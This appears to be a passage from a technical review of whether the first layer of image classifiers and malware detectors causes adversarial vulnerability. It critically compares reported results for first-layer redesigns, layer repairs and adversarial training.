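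In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) repair a trained network without changing its weights. They look for neurons or channels that behave differently on clean and attacked inputs, then overwrite the suspicious activations with values typical of clean inputs, or set them to zero if only attacks activate them. They report that repairing a single layer gives about 85% of the improvement from repairing all layers, and that early layers yield the largest gains. Their results for individual models are less uniform. Cuckoo and Ember are malware detectors, which classify programs as harmful or harmless. The figures for the three image models are for PGD attacks.

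| Model | What "layer 0" is | Accuracy under attack, no repair | Layer 0 repaired | Best other layer repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember (malware) | Fully connected layer | 0.05% | 77.16% | 57.21% |
| Cuckoo (malware) | Fully connected layer | 52.58% | 87.85% | 57.61% |
| MNIST | The image's pixels | 3.50% | 65.80% | 11.70% |
| CIFAR-10, plain CNN | First convolution | 3.96% | 15.36% | 29.26% |
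| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | First convolution | 7.15% | 11.10% | 60.73% |

Repairing layer 0 worked best only in the malware detectors and in the MNIST model, where it meant correcting the input itself. In the two convolutional networks, repairing the first convolution helped little, and repairs worked best deeper in the network, which in the ResNet-18 meant the second group of residual blocks. DeepProv's results therefore don't support the idea that the first convolution is the source of the vulnerability in CNNs. Its gains also count as robustness only if they hold against an attacker who knows about the repairs.

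Images that fool the complete network evidently still carry much of the information about their class well beyond the first convolution, so the first layer does not damage them irreparably. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that features from the middle and later layers of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 can still correctly classify 46.1% of attacked images, compared with 4.9% for the network's own output. Classifying from these features lowers clean accuracy from 92.24% to 80.01%. Yu and colleagues' attacks on intermediate features suggest that an attacker who targeted this classifier directly could lower the 46.1%.

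### A transplanted first layer

The best evidence that the first layer is the source of the vulnerability comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Its image part is often a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, converts each patch to a list of numbers with a single convolution, and processes the lists with attention, which lets every patch draw on information from the others. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a standard CLIP and a version given further, adversarial training. They moved parts of the robust version into the standard one, starting from the input, without retraining.

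Transplanting only the first convolution from the robust version raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0% on a set of object photographs. Also transplanting the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. The robust version's first convolution responds more strongly to low frequencies and less to high ones, so it blurs the input and weakens fine-grained perturbations.

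The same operation failed in Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, where a robust first convolution in front of retrained natural layers left accuracy at 0%. Several differences could explain this. The CLIP experiment left the standard later layers unchanged, whereas the ResNet's later layers were retrained on clean images and could have restored the sensitivity that the new kernels had removed. The robust CLIP began as a copy of the standard one, so its first layer probably still suited the standard later layers. CLIP's first kernels also span a whole patch and can separate coarse from fine patterns far better than a 3 by 3 kernel can. The CLIP experiment also used half the perturbation budget. Its result shows that a first convolution can account for much of a network's robustness, but it is weak evidence about small kernels in a ResNet-20.

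### Is training needed at all?

Training cannot have made an untrained first layer vulnerable, so Daniely and Mehalel's theorem about CNNs with random weights offers another way to approach the question. For any fixed image, the theorem holds with probability at least 95% over the random draw of the weights. The "most" in their paper's title therefore refers to random draws, not to the trained networks that people use.

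The proof assumes that every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. It also assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers, that it chooses between two classes by the sign of a single number, and that the number of channels does not grow too much from one layer to the next. Image classifiers fit this last condition poorly at the first layer, which in the ResNet-20 turns three colour channels into 16. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to extend the proof to the ReLU.

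The argument needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output is no larger than some constant a. The gradient of the output with respect to the image has a length of at least C. And within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

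(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than *a*, so the sign flips. The constants do not grow with the image, but the image's length as a list of numbers does, so for large images the necessary change becomes a tiny fraction of the whole.

In the random networks that Daniely and Mehalel study, the first layer is only a place where a perturbation can enter, as is every other convolution. They show that the singular values of each convolution stay below a constant, so no convolution, including the first, can enlarge a perturbation by much. The decisive step seems to be the last one, where the network adds up all its features with random weights. The contributions of the clean image mostly cancel in this sum, whereas those of a well-chosen perturbation all shift it in the same direction.

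The theorem shows that adversarial perturbations can exist without training, at least in the networks it covers, but training still matters. A random network's outputs are meaningless, so changing one is less remarkable than making a good classifier mistake a ship for a frog. The same ResNet design can also have 0% or 48% accuracy under attack depending on how it is trained, so the architecture alone does not make small adversarial perturbations unavoidable.

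Natural training can also increase vulnerability as it continues. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that vulnerability rises with the size of the loss gradient at the input. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum sometimes improved test accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

Part of such a decline may occur in the early layers. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed a ResNet-18 through natural training and compared its features for clean images with those for the same images with corruptions such as noise or blur. In the first layer and the first group of blocks, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then grew less similar. Deeper layers showed no such trend. When they froze the shallow layers of a ResNet-50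 early in training and kept training the rest, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images rose from 39.2% to 42.5%.

This agrees with Chowers and Weiss's formula, in which the first layer's strongest response moves towards finer patterns as training continues. But Yang and colleagues tested only ordinary corruptions, and a three-point gain against noise and blur may not hold against an attacker who can choose the perturbation.

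## Can a different first layer protect a network trained only on clean images?

If ordinary training leaves the first layer vulnerable, a better-designed first layer should protect a network that still trains only on clean images. Several groups have built such layers since 2018. Their results vary widely, and the largest gains appear either at very small perturbation budgets or against attacks that gradient masking may have hindered.

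### The adversarial noise filter

In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) redesigned the first layer of several standard networks and called it an adversarial noise filter. In ResNet-20, the new layer has 256 kernels of size 15 by 15 instead of 16 kernels of size 3 by 3. A max-pooling step then replaces each value in a feature map with the largest value in a 5 by 5 window.

The idea comes from signal processing. A large kernel averages over many pixels, which reduces random noise, and Suresh and colleagues expected max-pooling to weaken adversarial noise further. Pooling also loses detail, so they added channels to preserve it. They used the same settings in every network and attacked with a perturbation size of 1/255, which is one brightness level.

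| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, old → new first layer | AutoAttack at 1/255, old → new first layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.26% → 83.09% | 12.41% → 55.14% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.42% → 80.44% | 43.83% → 60.42% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.29% → 87.14% | 42.24% → 62.27% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.34% → 54.86% | 1.01% → 21.58% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% → 62.22% | 10.88% → 41.09% |
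| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 69.7% → 60.98% | 24.08% → 28.08% |

Every network became more robust but less accurate on clean images. ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose 43 points under attack and fell 8 points on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose 4 points under attack and fell almost 9 points on clean images.

On the full ImageNet, the new layer did not make a cleanly trained network robust, so Suresh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the layer on images from a one-step PGD attack at 4/255. This network reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack and 61.67% on clean images. They compare this with 1.05% under AutoAttack for a network with the standard first layer, but it is unclear how they trained that network, because the published paper labels it as adversarially trained and their 2024 preprint calls it only "Baseline". They also cite an adversarially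 trained ResNet-50 from an earlier study, which scored 24.32%.

The new layer also changes the rest of the network. In ResNet-20, the next convolution receives 256 channels instead of 16, so its 16 kernels have 36,864 weights instead of 2,304. The new first layer itself has 172,800 weights, compared with about 270,000 in the whole original network. In VGG16, Suresh and colleagues also removed all the later max-pooling steps. To find out which changes mattered, they tested every combination of the three in ResNet-20:

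| First layer of ResNet-20 | Clean accuracy | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.26% | 27.22% |
| 256 kernels | 91.16% | 29.91% |
| Max-pooling | 88.35% | 45.37% |
| 15 by 15 kernels | 85.68% | 45.54% |
| 256 kernels and max-pooling | 89.72% | 49.92% |
| 15 by 15 kernels and 256 kernels | 86.64% | 40.12% |
| 15 by 15 kernels and max-pooling | 80.99% | 51.71% |
| All three | 83.09% | 59.93% |

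Extra width alone adds less than three points, so it cannot explain most of the gain. Max-pooling with 256 small kernels gives the best trade-off, adding almost 23 points under PGD and losing 1.5 on clean images. Large kernels add another ten points under PGD but lose more than six on clean images.

### Does the layer filter out adversarial noise?

Averaging over more pixels reduces random noise but not necessarily an attacker's perturbation. If a kernel's weights are equal and add up to 1, brightening every pixel by ε shifts the kernel's output by ε, whatever its size. By the earlier formula, the attacker's advantage over random noise grows from a factor of 9 for a 3×3×3 kernel to 45 for a 15×15×3 kernel.

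A large kernel can still restrict which perturbations work if it is smooth, because the attacker then has to use coarser patterns. Photographs already contain strong coarse patterns, so a small addition to them has less effect on the network's output. The frequency plots of Suresh and colleagues fit this explanation. PGD perturbations for the original ResNet-20 contained strong high frequencies, while those for the redesigned network were concentrated at very low frequencies.

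Max-pooling has a similar limitation. If no value in a window changes by more than s, neither does the maximum, but an attacker who raises every value by s still raises the maximum by s. The window also moves one position at a time, so a single large value can appear in up to 25 outputs. In the preprint's supplement, Suresh and colleagues moved the window two positions at a time, which discards about three quarters of the outputs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 55.23% to 56.56%.

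Their main evidence for filtering is that a signal-to-noise score, measured after the first residual block, rose from 22.66 to 89.92. The score divides the peak brightness of the input image by the size of the change in the features. Scaling all the features down to a quarter would therefore quadruple the score without making the network more robust. Dividing by the size of the clean features, as the perturbation-to-signal ratio does, would avoid this problem.

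The score does not track robustness closely either. ResNet-20 scored higher with max-pooling alone (65.65) than with max-pooling and 256 kernels (61.79), but its accuracy under PGD was lower.

### Larger budgets and gradient masking

The gains on CIFAR-10 disappear at the usual budget of 8/255. The supplement gives these results for the redesigned ResNet-20, in a run with 83.34% clean accuracy:

| Budget | Fast gradient sign method | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
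|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.00% | 60.23% | 55.23% |
| 2/255 | 40.18% | 36.79% | 27.12% |
| 4/255 | 21.83% | 11.02% | 2.97% |
| 8/255 | 12.35% | 0.85% | 0.00% |

The original ResNet-20 had 11.40% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 0.06% at 2/255. The redesigned network's accuracy fell to 11.40% between 2/255 and 4/255. The new layer therefore lets the network withstand perturbations two to four times as large, but the network remains completely vulnerable at the standard budget.

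Even the result at 1/255 could be too high if the layer masks gradients. PGD takes forty steps, so it should do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, which takes one. When it does worse, that is a warning sign that the gradients may be pointing the attack in the wrong direction. In the main results, PGD was 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points less successful than the one-step method with the new layer in the ResNet-20, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 for CIFAR-10, the WideResNet for CIFAR-100 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

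This is weak evidence that the gradients are useless. Within a single brightness level, the loss may be nearly linear, so one full-size step is close to optimal and PGD's small steps can fall slightly short. From 2/255 upwards, PGD is clearly the stronger attack, and its success rate approaches 100% as the perturbation budget grows, which would not happen if the gradients were useless.

The original network also had higher accuracy under PGD (27.03%) than under AutoAttack (12.41%). This gap is larger than the redesigned network's, so the PGD attack was probably weak in general rather than hindered by the new layer.

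AutoAttack partly addresses the concern because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But Square Attack searches by trial and error, so its failure is weaker evidence than the failure of a good gradient attack. Max-pooling could hinder gradient attacks because it passes a gradient only to the largest value in each window, ignoring a close second that a small change could make the largest. An attacker who knew about the layer could replace max-pooling with a smooth average weighted towards the largest values when computing gradients, and still test each image on the real network. Suresh and colleagues used only standard attacks, so the 55% at 1/255 is an upper limit.

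### Fixed thresholds

A much simpler first layer works on handwritten digits. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, replaced the first convolution of an MNIST classifier with two fixed channels:

ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε))

where x is the brightness of a pixel. With ε at 0.1 and no adversarial training, the network was nearly as robust at a budget of 0.1 as the best published models of the time.

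Schmidt and colleagues explain the result with a simplified dataset in which every pixel is exactly −1 or +1. If an attacker can only change each pixel by less than 1, rounding every value to the nearer of −1 and +1 restores the clean image exactly. MNIST pixels are close to two-valued, but CIFAR-10 pixels are not, and the thresholding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Mądry and colleagues, who found that hand-built thresholds did not protect an MNIST network without adversarial training. The difference in perturbation budgets may explain this. With both ε and the budget at 0.1, an attacker can lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.9, which reduces the first channel from 0.9 to 0.8, a loss of 11%. With both at 0.3, the usual value on MNIST, the channel falls from 0.7 to 0.4, a loss of 43%. Black pixels are fully protected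 in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues also tested only with PGD, an attack that thresholds can stall.

### Frequency-based first layers

Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, replaced the first few convolutions of several networks with the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG compression. The transform divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each colour channel of a block with 64 numbers, one per fixed wave pattern. It is equivalent to a convolution with 192 fixed kernels and a stride of eight pixels.

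This layer cannot filter anything out by itself. The 64 wave patterns are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, so the transform preserves the l2 length of every signal and perturbation, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio stays the same as in the pixels. Any gain must come from how the remaining layers use the frequencies, or from removing the convolutions that the transform replaced.

Liao and colleagues trained on clean images and attacked with 100 steps of PGD at budgets of 0.003 and 0.01, or about 0.8/255 and 2.6/255. The results depend heavily on the network and dataset:

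| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, standard → frequency layer | PGD at 0.003 | PGD at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% → 78.0% | 60.8% → 62.7% | 24.1% → 26.4% |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 80.2% → 80.8% | 57.6% → 67.2% | 14.4% → 31.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.2% → 77.1% | 19.6% → 58.4% | 0.8% → 18.5% |
| DenseNet, Imagenette | 78.2% → 78.2% | 60.2% → 61.2% | 25.6% → 28.2% |

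Unlike the noise filter, the frequency layer hardly affected clean accuracy. But the standard ResNet-18 had 78.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 94.85% of the naturally trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench*, so these are weak networks to start from.

When Liao and colleagues limited how much the attack could change the frequencies instead of the pixels, accuracy fell to near zero in most cases. This attack is not comparable with the others because it could change a pixel by up to 0.122, or about 31 brightness levels.

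### Imitating the visual cortex

VOneNet, a 2020 design, puts a simulation of the primary visual cortex (the first cortical area to process visual signals) at the front of a CNN. In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) consider such designs promising but criticise their random layers, which can make training unstable. Randomness also complicates testing because the gradient changes between runs, so an attacker has to average over many runs to find a reliable direction.

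Such a front end may help by making a network rely less on fine detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this explanation in a different kind of brain-inspired network. These networks have an ordinary first layer, but training pushes their penultimate layer towards brain activity recorded while people looked at images. Training with activity from later visual areas made the networks more robust than training with activity from the primary visual cortex.

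Shao and colleagues analysed the PGD perturbations that fooled each network at 4/255 to see which frequencies it relied on. Across the networks, robustness correlated strongly with reliance on low frequencies (below 3.5 cycles per image, correlation 0.87) and on a middle band important to human vision (28 to 56 cycles per image, 0.98). It correlated negatively with reliance on the next higher band (−0.81).

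They then trained networks to favour these bands directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the position of the patterns outside the chosen band, so that only that band still showed the object clearly. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best. Favouring the middle band or both bands made the networks less robust than ordinary training did. The low-frequency networks changed their frequency use far more than the brain-guided ones but gained less robustness.

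Relying on coarse patterns therefore cannot fully explain the brain-guided networks' robustness. The result also casts some doubt on whether blocking high frequencies is enough to make a first layer robust. But Shao and colleagues changed only the training images, so their networks could still respond to fine patterns that an attacker added. A first layer that blocks fine patterns would also block them in attacked images.

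### Changing the training penalty instead of the layer

*DeepDefense* keeps the standard layers and adds a penalty to the training loss. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, penalise a layer when its features F do not point in the same direction as the gradient of the loss with respect to them:

penalty = β · (1 − cosine of the angle between F and ∇L)

where β sets the strength. If the two directions match exactly, a small change perpendicular to the features has no first-order effect on the loss. The remaining direction makes all the features stronger or weaker together, which Lin and colleagues expect to be mostly harmless.

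One of their CIFAR-10 networks used the penalty only in the first convolution. They compared it with an unprotected network and an adversarially trained one, on images that all the networks classified correctly:

| Attack | Unprotected | Adversarial training | First-layer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 73.17% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 55.41% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 54.34% |
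| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 21.53% |

The fall in accuracy from 73.17% under PGD to 21.53% under targeted Auto-PGD is a much clearer sign of gradient masking than any of the noise-filter results. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of a loss like the one used in training, and the first-layer penalty turns that gradient towards a nearly harmless direction. A targeted attack instead raises the score of a chosen wrong class, and the penalty does not directly control the gradient used for this. Under targeted Auto-PGD, the penalty did worse than adversarial training.

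The alignment is also weaker on new images. The average cosine in the first layer was 0.94 on the training set but 0.47 on the test set. At a cosine of 0.47, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the features has 88% of the gradient's length.

The experiment has other problems. Lin and colleagues omit the attack budgets from these results, and their adversarially trained network was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, although Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack. They also report 86.34% accuracy for the unprotected network under AutoAttack. That test cannot have worked properly, because AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.12%. Extending the penalty to the first three layers raised accuracy by a few points under most attacks but lowered it to 19.35% under targeted Auto-PGD.

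### Larger feature maps and later blocks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, enlarged the feature maps instead of changing the kernels. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2025. They argue that larger maps help when the network averages them before classification. If a perturbation changes the H × W values of a map independently, with an average change of zero and each change between a and b, the probability that their average moves by γ or more is at most

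2 · exp(−2HWγ² / (b − a)²)

This limit shrinks quickly as the map grows. Max-pooling lacks this advantage because a larger map is more likely to contain an extreme value. The argument applies to random noise but not to an attacker's coordinated changes.

The measured gains are small, and Xu and colleagues obtained them with adversarial training. Doubling the width and height of the input to a ResNet-18 raised the share of predictions that PGD at 8/255 left unchanged from 55.67% to 57.11%, while tripling them raised it only to 55.71%. In another test, they removed downsampling from the network's second stage. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 48.72% to 49.83%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.15% to 86.17%. Few defences improve both measures at once, but this change does not replace adversarial training.

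Meleshin and colleagues argue that a protective block works better near the end of a network. Their networks rate image quality rather than classify images, and an attacker tries to raise the rating. The block's main component is a convolution that preserves the length of its input and so cannot amplify a perturbation. They inserted the block at different depths and measured how much an attack raised the rating and how well ratings of clean images agreed with human judgements (a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement).

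| Position of the block | Increase in rating under attack | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.409 | 0.926 |
| Before the first convolutional block | 0.415 | 0.766 |
| Before the second | 0.508 | 0.793 |
| Before the fourth | 0.402 | 0.854 |
| Before the sixth | 0.289 | 0.923 |

Placed at the front of the network, the block gave no protection and made the ratings much worse. A convolution that preserves length passes on the perturbation at full size, and the later layers can still amplify it. The noise filter, by contrast, is meant to remove part of the perturbation, so this result does not rule it out. Rating quality also depends on fine detail that a classifier can often do without, which may be why changing the input made the ratings so much worse.

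### Compared with adversarial training

Suresh and colleagues report that their redesigned ResNet-20 does better than adversarial training, but they compared it with a weak baseline, a ResNet-20 trained with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. That baseline had 70.31% clean accuracy and 36.47% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench* has 46.34% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 must be at least that high. Its clean accuracy is similar to that of the redesigned ResNet-20.

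Xu and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison at 2/255. Their standard ResNet-18, trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, has 82.56% clean accuracy, and PGD at 2/255 leaves 86.54% of its predictions unchanged. Even if every changed prediction was originally correct, the network would still classify at least 69% of all images correctly. The redesigned ResNet-20 has 36.79% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Some of the difference is due to ResNet-18 being a much larger network.

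The new layer also lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.2 percentage points. In Bunzel's comparison, the 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an exactly matching naturally trained baseline lost an average of 7.9 points, with a range of 2.2 to 15.8. The ten most robust models had a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, about ten points above the redesigned ResNet-20, but they are far larger and many used extra training data.

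The noise filter's main advantage is that it avoids the extra training time of adversarial training, but its large kernels offset part of that saving. In VGG16, the new first layer produces feature maps of 20 by 20 values and needs about 69 million multiplications per image, compared with 1.8 million for the original layer.
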